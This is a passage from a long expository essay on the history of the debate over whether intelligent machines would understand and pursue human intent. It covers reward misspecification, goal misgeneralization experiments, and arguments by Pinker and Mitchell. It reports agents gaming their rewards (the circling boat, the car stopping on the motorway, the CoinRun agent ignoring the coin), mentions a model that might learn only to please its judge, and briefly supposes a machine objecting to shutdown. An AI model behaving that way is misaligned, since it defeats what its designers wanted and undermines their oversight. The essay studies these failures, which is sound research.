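Bensinger writes of "lines of code", and he assumes that programmers must set out the machine's values before it can understand them. Muehlhauser and Helm are explicit about a similar assumption. They set aside machines that pursue a reward signal, and consider a machine whose formula assigns a value to each state of the world. (They cite Hibbard, among others, for this. The old opponents had drawn closer by then: in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Muehlhauser noted that the two had "substantial common ground".)

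The claim that a genie could know what was intended and not care does not depend on the objective being written by hand, because a learned objective can also miss the intent. In Hibbard's proposal, the machine would learn from examples what happiness looks like. Yudkowsky objected that it might learn the wrong thing and keep pursuing it after it knew better.

The argument about timing is more vulnerable because it relies on the motives being fixed before the understanding arrives. Below *Magical Categories*, a commenter asked Bensinger why the machine's values should be walled off from its growing intelligence. If its moral sense could develop along with everything else, the commenter argued, each generation of machines should get better at ethics. Another commenter warned that a machine free to revise its objective would find it simplest to switch to something very easy, such as watching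 a counter go up. The first replied that such a machine would be useless but would hardly destroy the world. Neither could point to a working system, and their disagreement was about what engineers would one day build.

Engineers instead built language models, which learn to understand ethical language well from enormous amounts of text before anyone trains them to behave in a particular way. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers in the light of written principles, and is then trained on the results and on a model's judgements about which answers follow the principles better. Critics of Bensinger's essay have since cited this as a case of something he seemed to treat as wishful thinking, in which a system's understanding of a sentence helps to shape its motives, with no ghost in the machine to interpret it. Programmers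 therefore do not have to write down a theory of human values for a seed AI that cannot understand it. They still have to rely on training to make the model care about the principles themselves, but the training directly rewards only answers that the judging model approves of, so a model that simply wanted to please the judge would earn the same reward.

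## 2016–2022: Trained agents that kept their skill and pursued the wrong goal

Hibbard, Yudkowsky and Loosemore argued about machines that nobody had built. From 2016, researchers could also argue about small working systems that failed in measurable ways in games and simulations. Nearly all of these systems came from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program (the "agent") acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. The reward serves as the objective, and the method gives the agent no information about why people chose it.

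### The boat race

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

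An example with invented numbers shows how circling can score more than racing. Suppose the course has 30 targets worth 10 points each and takes two minutes, so a clean race scores 300 points. A circle through three targets takes ten seconds and scores 30 points, so two minutes of circling scores 12 × 30 = 360.

DeepMind (2020) classes the points as a *shaping reward*, a payment for steps on the way to a result that would otherwise be hard to learn. Such payments can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In its simplest form, this means giving every position a value Φ, such as minus the distance left to the finish, and paying for each move only the change:

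reward for a move = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

These rewards add up to zero over a full circle, because the boat ends where it began. But the targets in the lagoon rewarded it again on every lap.

Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. They also suggested training an agent on many similar games, so that it could infer a "common sense" reward function in which finishing the race matters. Critics of the literal-machine stories expect something similar from an intelligent machine, but here the common sense has to become part of the reward. Clark and Amodei warned that this inference could also go wrong. If driving off the road carries a small penalty in most racing games, the agent might wrongly conclude that the penalty is also small where the stakes are higher.

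A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments. In some of them, the agent saw a reward while a hidden function scored how well it did what the designers wanted. Two standard learning programs did quite well on the visible reward but poorly on the hidden score. The researchers had expected this because neither program had a mechanism for dealing with the difference.

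### When more capable agents do worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents would serve their makers better even when trained on a faulty reward. They used four environments: road traffic, Covid-19 policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they wrote a "true" reward that represented what they wanted and one or more plausible but faulty substitutes, nine in all. They trained agents on the substitutes and scored them on both rewards. They varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of the neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Other tests varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations.

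In the clearest case, the agent controls a car that is joining a motorway. It is meant to reduce the average commuting time but is rewarded for the average speed of all the cars, which also seems to favour smooth traffic. Agents with small networks merged, but agents with larger ones stopped the car and left it there, because merging slows down the more numerous cars already on the motorway. Suppose nine cars are doing 30 metres per second and one is standing still. The average speed is 27. If the tenth car merges and everybody slows to 25, the average is 25. Stopping therefore gives the higher average speed, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

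With five of the nine substitutes, more capable agents earned more of the stated reward and less of the intended one. Besides the motorway, these included a Covid-19 reward that left out the political damage from restrictions and an insulin reward that measured health risk instead of cost. With four of the five, the intended score fell suddenly once the agent passed some threshold of capability, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. The small motorway agents drove sensibly, so testing a weaker system first may not reveal a specification error.

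Yudkowsky had described this pattern with the cauldron, but it is not universal. In Riverraid, larger agents did better on the intended reward even though the stated reward was faulty. The experimenters chose the nine substitute rewards themselves, so the figure of five out of nine can't be used to estimate how often real engineers would meet the problem.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

The boat and the motorway car did what their rewards favoured, so a programmer who noticed the problem could rewrite the reward. In *goal misgeneralization*, the reward may already be correct. The agent keeps its skill in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, because it has learned a goal that matched the reward only in training.

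Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believed were the first demonstrations in trained agents. (They took up the present name in the 2022 version, Langosco, Koch and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.) The definition compares the agent's behaviour with the best behaviour for two rewards, the intended reward R and some other reward R′:

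- in training: agent's behaviour ≈ best for R′ ≈ best for R
- in the new situations: agent's behaviour ≈ best for R′, which differs from best for R

Because the first line holds, nobody can discover the problem by watching the agent in training. Koch and colleagues say an agent has a goal when describing it that way helps predict what it does, so the definition implies nothing about what is inside the network.

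### CoinRun

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) designed for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. A program can generate as many levels as needed. The character starts at the far left and must get past fixed and moving obstacles, which kill it on contact, to reach a single coin at the far right. A level ends when the character dies, gets the coin or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps. The only reward is for getting the coin.

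Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could still reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin. They sometimes ran into it by accident, but often they missed it and carried on to the end of the level, where there was nothing to collect.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) at the company Aligned AI repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and published exact rates for 50,000 test levels. For comparison, they used a blind program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. They also tested their own proprietary method, ACE, which uses unrewarded images from the new levels to generate two rewards that both fit the training data, one for getting the coin and one for getting to the right.

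| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Blind program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Agent with standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person picked the right candidate | 71.70% |

The standard agent missed the coin in about 41% of the levels, including any in which it died or got stuck. It got the coin in the other 59%, but the blind program does nearly as well, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points may come simply from avoiding hazards. When they watched the agent play, they saw it jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Their corrected agent went back for the coin in the same situation. It also scored higher, but that may partly be because it had practised on levels of the new type.

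Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Randomizing its position in even 2% of levels removed most of the failures.

The agent could also have failed by losing its skill. When Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the image the agent saw, it no longer played competently. They count this as a failure of capability, since the agent wasn't achieving anything in particular.

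To measure the difference, the researchers compared two explanations of a path across a grid: either an agent was heading for some square, or a device was reacting in fixed ways to whatever was in front of it. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. For paths that wandered until they happened on a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The researchers generated these paths with simple rules, so the exercise tested the measure, not a trained network.

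### What the CoinRun agent had learned

Koch and colleagues found that the two parts of their agents had departed from the goal of reaching the coin in different ways. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been aiming for the places the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. So the agent had no single substitute goal, such as reaching the wall.

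In another experiment, the reward in training was a yellow gem in a maze. The test maze contained a yellow star and a red gem, and the agent went for the star in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, so the agent's preference for colour came from the network's inductive bias.

A third experiment resembles the contraception example that Soares took from evolution. The agent collects keys to open chests and gets a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, which made keys valuable, but the test reversed that ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It seemed to pursue keys for their own sake, when they had been only a means to the reward.

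### A bad guide and a needless question

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, collected further cases at DeepMind. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training another player, an expert, visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it, which always gave the right order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still found its way and kept up with its partner, but it followed the anti-expert and collected penalties, even though it could observe the negative reward.

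The second case involves Gopher, a large language model. The researchers gave it ten worked examples in which the model evaluates an expression with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, after asking the user for their values. Gopher could also handle expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were no unknowns, it still asked at least one question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

This shows that the problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning, though the word "goal" fits this case loosely. Gopher had learned to continue text, and all ten examples contained questions, so it may just have been continuing the pattern.

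### Telling the two failures apart

An observer cannot tell from unwanted behavior alone whether a machine's objective was wrong or the machine learned the wrong goal. Koch and colleagues offer a simple test: check how the agent scores on the reward it was trained with.

| | Wrong objective | Wrongly learned goal |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Boat race | CoinRun |
| Score on the stated reward when it fails | High | Low |
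| Can it show during training? | Yes | No, if the two goals always agree there |
| Remedy | Correct the reward | Include situations in which the goals differ |

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur in one system, since people may specify a goal imperfectly and the machine may then generalise it badly.

These examples support different conclusions about competence. The boat shows that an agent uses its skill for whatever earns reward, and the motorway experiment shows that more skill can make a wrong objective more harmful. Neither shows a loss of goal robustness, because these agents never had the intended goal and were still in their training environment. CoinRun is the direct evidence that an agent can keep its competence without goal robustness, because its agent could still dodge obstacles in the new levels but did not pursue the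 coin.

Correcting a wrongly learned goal depends on how training weighs rare cases. Suppose that one level in a hundred has the coin away from the end. An agent that always runs to the end, and misses the coin in those levels, averages 0.99, while a coin-seeker averages 1.00. Training that aims for a high average may produce the first agent because the scores are so close. Training can instead compare agents by their worst *regret*, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. The runner's worst regret is 1, compared with 0 for the coin-seeker.

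*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training can still produce the wrong goal when it gets close to the best average performance, but not when it gets close to the smallest worst-case regret. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary varied training, though they did not always find the best solution. If the coin is at the end of every training level, however, an agent that seeks the coin and one that heads for the end both have zero regret, so someone still has to think of including levels with the coin elsewhere.

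It remains difficult to predict what an agent will do in a situation nobody anticipated. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a predictive understanding as still lacking. Its experiments train agents to seek one object, or two in succession, and then record which object they choose when both are present.

### Do these agents know too little to count?

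The CoinRun agent received images and a reward, but no information about what a coin is for or what anyone wanted. Loosemore could fairly say that it lacked the common sense he expects to prevent a disaster, so its failure tells us little about a machine that has it. Koch and colleagues admit that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to choose the coin over the end of the level when training never distinguished them. They answer that this is what makes the problem hard, and that more realistic environments are also likely to contain proxies that closely match the reward in training but not later.

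The critics can add that a person who sat down at CoinRun without instructions would probably go for the coin, because coins in games are usually worth having. Background knowledge would favour one of the two possible goals, even though the reward favoured neither. Koch and colleagues themselves suggest that when the true reward is hard to predict, a larger network may be less likely to learn a substitute, because it can model the true reward better. If so, broad concepts would make the right goal easier to learn, and these experiments would overstate the danger from more intelligent systems.

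However, better knowledge helps only if the part of the system that selects goals uses it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues, much as Soares does, that if an agent plans with one learned model that predicts outcomes and another that estimates how rewarding they would be, better predictions do not correct biased reward estimates. CoinRun agents do not plan this way, so they don't test the argument.

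The two cases from Shah and colleagues go slightly further than CoinRun towards answering the critics. The sphere agent had information that should have counted against following its guide, and Gopher had been trained on far more text than any CoinRun agent. But neither is close to a machine that understands a person's wishes and disregards them, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. Together with CoinRun, the two cases refute the idea that an agent which acts skilfully in a new situation must still have the goal its makers rewarded. They don't show whether an agent that understood its makers would fail in the same way, or how often failures happen when nobody is trying to cause them.

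To illustrate a machine with that understanding, Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned its job before the Covid-19 pandemic, when people nearly always wanted to meet their friends in person. The assistant knows that its user, Alice, would now prefer a video call. But it learned to pursue in-person meetings, so it tries to arrange one anyway.

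## 2018–2022: The case that general intelligence brings common sense, and that common sense rests on analogy

The boat, the motorway car and the CoinRun agent had no common sense, so a critic could argue that a generally intelligent machine would behave differently. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Melanie Mitchell both made versions of this argument between 2018 and 2022. Pinker thinks that anything worth calling intelligence includes the ability to weigh one aim against another. Mitchell thinks that general intelligence needs humanlike common sense, which in turn needs analogy. She also doubts that a mind with these abilities could simply be given its goals from outside.

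### Pinker's "artificially stupid" machine

Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, which Pinker adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, describes the standard stories of AI disaster. An AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. Another makes paper clips out of our possessions and bodies, and a third puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting" because they require people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can work out how to rewire brains but wreaks havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

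Pinker argues that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "*is* intelligence", rather than an extra that engineers might forget to install. He says the same of working out what a speaker means in context. A robot would respond to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the maître d' over its head, he says, only in a television comedy. In a 2018 interview, Quillette's *Steven Pinker Counter-Enlightenment Convictions Surprisingly Resilient*, he said that a system pursuing paper clips while oblivious to every other goal would be "artificially stupid".

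This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the same extract, where Pinker dismisses the fear that clever machines will want to rule us. He says there that goals are extraneous to intelligence and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". A designed AI, he suggests, could be like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for human diners. This view is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. But if intelligence does not come with goals, it does not come with concern for the people below the dam. A controller might balance the water level against electricity output and wear on the sluice gates better than any engineer, and still give no weight to the town.

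Pinker's point about reading intentions works better, but it applies only to a machine whose objective is to do what people ask, not to one whose objective is a reading on a water gauge. Loosemore's Nanny would be the first kind if it had a sentence to interpret.

Pinker also doubts that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea. He describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. But such a machine could be superb at chemistry and poor at understanding requests, which is roughly what he finds absurd in the stories. He later described a mild case in Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023). He was impressed that the chatbot could write the Gettysburg Address in the style of Donald Trump, but when he asked it whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., was alive at noon, it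 replied that nobody had specified this.

Pinker's argument about engineers is stronger. In an email to the biologist Jerry Coyne, published on Why Evolution Is True as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he grants that a machine designed only to make paper clips might wreak havoc. He says this is why nobody would build one, and that even his Cuisinart food processor has a safety guard. He accuses Russell of a "two-step": imagining an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards, then announcing that we need safeguards. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker adds that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics and made technology safer.

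This is a good reason to expect people to be careful, but it is no longer an argument about what intelligence includes. The machine is safe because somebody fitted a guard, and to do that they had to foresee the danger. The Cuisinart's makers knew that its blades could cut fingers, but OpenAI's researchers did not foresee the circling boat. Testing would catch many such mistakes, but tests on a weaker system can miss them, as with the motorway car. Learning from accident statistics also requires enough survivable accidents to study.

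### Copycat and the puzzle of xyz

Mitchell's argument has roots in her early work with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. She was teaching high school mathematics in New York when she read his book about minds and machines, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). According to *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, a 2021 interview in Quanta Magazine, she tracked him down and persuaded him to give her an internship. They spent the next six years on Copycat, a program that makes analogies. Hofstadter had proposed it in *The Copycat Project* (1984) as a model of how people come up with analogies and sense which ones are good.

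Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, defines analogy-making as perceiving two different things as "the same" at some abstract level. For example, a friend tells you that her flight from Boston to San Francisco was four hours late and the airline lost her four bags. You say the same thing happened to you, although you were flying from Adelaide to Perth, were two hours late and lost two of your three bags. Mitchell says people do this constantly, often without noticing. She regards the way human concepts "slip" to fit a new situation as one of the main differences between human thought and "the rigid literality of computers".

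To study this, Hofstadter invented puzzles with strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Almost everyone says ijl, because they see the change as "replace the last letter by the next one in the alphabet". But the example also fits "replace the last letter by d", which gives ijd, and "replace every c by d", which leaves ijk as it was. As with the smile detector, the example alone does not settle which rule is right. People nevertheless agree on a sensible one. (Mitchell jokes that those who truly preferred ijd would probably have been eaten by tigers in the Pleistocene.)

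People may then have to adapt the agreed rule. Applied literally to iijjkk, it gives iijjkl, but most people prefer iijjll because they replace the concept "letter" in the rule with "group of letters".

Copycat finds such slippages using three main mechanisms:

- The *Slipnet* is a network of concepts such as "first", "rightmost", "successor" and "opposite". A concept becomes active when the program notices an instance of it. The activity spreads to neighbouring concepts and fades if nothing renews it. Each link has a resistance to slippage, which can change. When "opposite" is active, for example, "successor" slips more easily to "predecessor".
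- *Codelets* are small processes that inspect the strings and propose structures. One might propose that c follows b, another that two k's form a group, and another that a letter in one string corresponds to a letter in the other. They compete and cooperate, rather like foraging ants. Promising structures get more attention, but chance plays a part in every decision, so the program never completely rules out an unlikely idea.
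- The *temperature* measures how badly organised the program's view of the puzzle is. It starts at 100 and falls as codelets build structures that fit together. When it is high, codelets choose more randomly, and when it is low, they mostly stick with what has worked.

Active concepts also trigger codelets that search for more instances of those concepts. The patterns the program finds therefore affect which concepts it uses, which in turn affects what it finds next.

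Now suppose that abc changes to abd, and the program has to change xyz in the same way. The obvious rule says to replace z by its successor, but z has none. Most people answer xya, going back to the start of the alphabet. Hofstadter and Mitchell made that impossible in Copycat's world, because they wanted to model how people get out of a dead end. Some people give up on part of the rule and answer xyd or xyy. But there is a better way out, which begins with noticing that abc sits at the very start of the alphabet and xyz at the very end. If a corresponds to z, the two strings are mirror images, and several concepts can slip to their opposites together:

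| In abc | In xyz |
|---|---|
| First letter of the alphabet | Last letter of the alphabet |
| Rightmost | Leftmost |
| Successor | Predecessor |

"Replace the rightmost letter by its successor" becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor". The leftmost letter of xyz is x and its predecessor is w, so the answer is wyz. Many people find this answer insightful even if they did not think of it themselves.

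Copycat does not always find the deepest answer. Mitchell ran it 1,000 times on this puzzle: if abc becomes abd, what does mrrjjj become? In 705 runs it treated the j's as a group and replaced them with the next letter, giving mrrkkk. In 42 runs it matched the lengths of the groups m, rr and jjj (1, 2 and 3) to the sequence a, b, c, and lengthened the last group to give mrrjjjj. The program measures the coherence of its answers by a "temperature", where lower is better, and the average final temperature was 21 for the rare answer and 43 for the common one.

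Copycat is a working program that can replace a literal rule with an apt one. But Hofstadter and Mitchell built its network of concepts by hand, so it never had to learn what "successor" or "opposite" meant. They also gave it both situations to compare, whereas a person often has to remember a suitable one. In 2021 Mitchell said that they had not known how to scale the program up to domains that people care about.

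Copycat also does not represent what the person setting the puzzle wants. It looks for coherent answers because its designers made coherence lower the temperature. In the Computing Community Consortium's *Interview with Melanie Mitchell Part 1*, Mitchell recalls comparing its behaviour with that of human volunteers and finding that it matched "to some extent". When people like its answers, it is because the designers' measure of a good analogy resembles their own.

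### The solar system and the atom

The psychologist Dedre Gentner, then at Bolt Beranek and Newman, where Teitelman had written DWIM, proposed a rival theory. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) argues that an analogy carries over relations between things and mostly drops their individual features. In one of her examples, "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is as good an analogy as "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4". The number 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, but only the doubling matters to the analogy.

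Her main example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and the planets to electrons, and the hearer has to decide which other features of the solar system apply to the atom.

| Fact about the solar system | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | No | It is a feature of one object |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | No | It is a relation, but unconnected with the others |
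| The sun attracts the planet | Yes | It belongs to the connected system |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | Yes | It belongs to the connected system |
| The planet revolves around the sun | Yes | It belongs to the connected system |

Gentner calls the preference for connected relations the *systematicity principle*. The connections are easiest to see in the equations. The force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, separated by a distance R, is

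- in the solar system: F = G × m₁m₂ / R²
- in the atom: F = k × q₁q₂ / R²

where q₁ and q₂ are the sizes of the electric charges, and G and k are constants. In both cases the force equals each body's mass times its acceleration:

F = m₁a₁ = m₂a₂

The force is the same on both bodies, so the lighter one accelerates more and orbits the heavier one. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet. Temperature does not appear in any of these equations, so the analogy leaves out "hotter than".

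Gentner and two colleagues later built the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program based on this theory. It takes two sets of logical statements, pairs up their parts and ranks the possible overall matches. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a larger system using the engine solved 56 of the 60 problems in a standard version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a grid of shapes. People had first separated the images into objects for the system.

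Mitchell agrees with Gentner that relations matter, but she objects that someone has to describe each situation in suitable terms before the program receives it, and that finding those terms is much of the work. For example, Joe Biden called himself a "bridge" to a future generation of leaders. A programmer might describe the Golden Gate Bridge as a relation among three things (the bridge, San Francisco and Marin County) and Biden's bridge as a relation between two (Biden and the future generation). The program could not then match them, although any listener understands the remark. Copycat describes and matches situations at the same time, and each process can change the other. Gentner's side has published replies. Both sides consider analogy central to thought, but they disagree about how it works.

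People may use distant analogies less readily than Mitchell suggests. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment with people who had seen films such as *Jurassic Park*. They read about a new situation with the same underlying structure as one in a film, and had to make a persuasive comparison. 70% used the film when the new situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not. Gentner concludes that people rarely make such connections spontaneously without some surface similarity, though experts do better in their own field.

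This makes analogy look less dependable in thoroughly unfamiliar situations, which is where the literal-machine stories are set. The problem doesn't arise in Mitchell's everyday examples, such as recognising a dog or sympathising over lost luggage, because they have plenty of surface similarities to help.

### From brittle systems to reading minds

Mitchell connects analogy to intent through what she calls "the barrier of meaning". Neural networks of the time did well on material like their training data but made strange errors on anything else. She told Quanta Magazine that a network could study millions of photographs of bridges and recognise a new bridge over a river, but could never extend the idea to "bridging the gender gap". She thinks such systems are brittle because they do not understand their data in any humanlike sense. People understand a new thing by mapping it onto something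 they already know, so she expects analogy to be the way past the barrier.

Her 2021 review includes an example of brittleness. Researchers had built a set of 70,000 puzzles called RAVEN, in the style of the matrices test, each with eight possible answers. The best network scored 60%, compared with about 84% for college students, and others soon improved on the network's score. Then another group noticed that the puzzle-makers had produced each of the seven wrong answers by changing one feature of the right one. If the right answer is a large black pentagon, for instance, most of the eight shapes will be large, most will be black and most will be pentagons. Anyone can therefore find the right answer by choosing the most common size, colour and shape, without looking at the puzzle. The group trained a network on the answer choices alone, and it scored about 90%.

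This was a specification error, because RAVEN's makers wanted reasoning but set a high score as the objective. It supports Mitchell's warning that a high score on an analogy test does not prove that the machine makes analogies.

Mitchell doubted that more data would help. In 2021 the language model GPT-3, trained to predict missing words, was producing very convincing prose. She said that some people expected such systems to learn abstraction eventually, given enough text, "but I don't think so". She argued that abstraction is for learning from very few examples, so a machine that needs thousands has "already lost the battle". Researchers have since given language models many analogy tests, with disputed results.

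She also suspects that a machine would need a body. Some visual puzzles require thinking in three dimensions, which she associates with having moved one's head around in the world. Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* cites research linking the brain structures used in thinking with those that control the senses and movement, and research suggesting that many abstract concepts have a physical basis. But she presents the conclusion about machines only as an intuition, telling Quanta that she does not know whether a machine has to go through that stage but thinks "it probably will". One critic complained that "embodied" is a slippery word. Reinforcement learning agents already perceive and act, and some networks learn from both pictures and text, so it is unclear what else a body would need to add.

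In the same interview, Mitchell describes *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others think and want, as "essentially a way of making an analogy", in which you put yourself in the other person's position and map your own mind onto theirs. On this view, a machine that was good at analogy could do the same with the person giving it an instruction. It would infer that someone who asks for less carbon dioxide wants to go on breathing, much as you infer that a friend who asks you to "kill the lights" wants them switched off.

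A machine can predict people by analogy with itself only if its mind resembles ours. If it has never been hungry or afraid, mapping its own mind onto a person's will give wrong answers. That fits Mitchell's view that machines need humanlike concepts and perhaps bodies. But there may be other ways to predict people. A naturalist can learn to predict what ants will do without imagining being one, and a machine might learn about people by observing many of them.

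Theory of mind also does not make anyone kind. Con artists are very good at working out what people want, and they use this knowledge to rob them. To show that an AI that understands people's intent would also carry it out, Mitchell needs another argument, that intelligence cannot be separated from values.

### Can anyone insert a goal?

Mitchell made that argument in her 2019 reply to Russell, first published in the New York Times. Russell, Bostrom and like-minded writers, whom she calls the "superintelligentsia", imagine a machine with all the flexibility of a human mind that keeps the speed, precision and programmability of a computer. Mitchell answers that human intelligence is "a strongly integrated system", in which emotions, desires and a sense of self cannot easily be separated from the rest. She expects the same of any generally intelligent machine. She expects its objectives to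 develop along with its other qualities as it lives in human society, rather than being "inserted". Its pursuit of them will be tempered by common sense, values and social judgement, without which she says general intelligence cannot exist.

She borrows an illustration from Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". Your neurons carry out complex calculations, but you cannot load numbers into them to add up your grocery bill. A thinking computer might likewise have fast circuits that it could not consciously use. This is a good warning against assuming that such a computer would be a perfect calculator. It is only limited reassurance, though, because people who cannot add fast use calculators, and a thinking computer could presumably do the same.

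By December 2022, when Mitchell wrote about alignment in Quanta Magazine, many alignment researchers favoured *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine infers people's values from their behaviour, much as Russell had proposed. A related approach had taught robots to do backflips by having people watch short clips of their attempts and pick the best. The writer Brian Christian thought it would not be a great stretch to teach kindness the same way. Mitchell strongly disagrees because we want an assistant to be truthful, for example, but sometimes also to protect someone's privacy, avoid an insult or keep a person safe, and nobody can list all such cases. She concludes that machines must first be able to grasp humanlike concepts, and she calls this AI's most important open problem.

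Some people who worry about advanced AI thought Mitchell had misunderstood their view on inserting goals into a machine. They don't believe anyone knows how to do this either, and they say much of the danger comes from not knowing how. The CoinRun agent supports their view. Both sides therefore expect a machine's goals to develop through its training. Mitchell is optimistic about the result because she imagines something like a human upbringing, but this has the same weakness as Hibbard's comparison with babies, since a human upbringing starts with a human brain.

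One reader of Mitchell's 2021 paper found it plausible that advanced AI would have emotions, cultural biases, a sense of self and common sense, but pointed out that sociopaths have all of these. Nobody would want to give sociopaths superhuman intelligence. Mitchell could reply that she also lists values and social judgement, which sociopaths lack or have in a damaged form. That would make her position harder to defend, because many sociopaths are generally intelligent by any ordinary standard, which would mean that general intelligence does not require decent values.

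Mitchell includes desires and "a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy" among the traits that belong together in a humanlike machine. Such a machine would be unlikely to flood a workshop because of a badly written formula, but it might object to being switched off, or to doing what people tell it, for the same reasons a person would. Her argument therefore does much less to rule out a machine that understands us perfectly but has different goals than it does to rule out a literal-minded one.

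### What the human evidence can support

In the 2021 paper, Mitchell says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of separating "pure rationality" from the emotions and cultural biases that shape our thinking. That may be true, but psychologists mostly study people, in whom these always occur together, so they would find this whether or not another kind of mind could have one without the other. Similarly, a zoologist who had studied only birds, bats and insects would find that powered flight always came with flapping wings, and would have no evidence from those animals that a propeller could work.

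But some features of human minds may exist because every general intelligence needs them. According to a summary of Mitchell's talk in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, it would be too hasty to assume that they are "mere design quirks of human beings". That is fair, since the zoologist would be right that anything heavier than air needs a way to generate lift, but could not tell from animals alone which features of flight were essential and which were particular to animals. It is equally hasty to assume that emotions and social judgement are essential, because evidence about that would have to come from minds built differently from ours.

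Mitchell often acknowledges her uncertainty about this. In 2019 she said she believed that general intelligence cannot be isolated from our apparent shortcomings, such as emotions and irrational biases, but wrote "I can't prove it". In 2021 she wrote only that it is "not at all clear" that the parts of human intelligence can be separated, and she listed how far they can be as an open question. She is much firmer in stating that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement, but she gives no separate evidence for that claim.

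She wrote in 2022 that without a better understanding of what intelligence is and how separable it is from the rest of our lives, "we cannot even define the problem" of alignment, let alone solve it. But if nobody knows whether great competence can exist without social judgement, we can't rule out Russell's climate controller.

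## 2019–2021: Whether the risk argument uses two meanings of intelligence

Mitchell treats common sense, values and social judgement as parts of general intelligence, but Russell's definition includes none of them. In BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, he explains that AI researchers started from the reasonable idea that people are intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives, then applied it to machines, whose objectives people have to supply. Russell thinks this was a mistake. He would rather build machines whose actions are likely to achieve *our* objectives, and he calls such machines "beneficial".

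On this definition, a machine could be highly intelligent and still do enormous harm. Brooks had imagined a program whose best plan for reaching its goals causes trouble for people, and Russell thought it "inevitable" that the program would go ahead with the plan. That is correct for a program that simply maximises a fixed objective, but Brooks could reply that he wouldn't call such a program smart.

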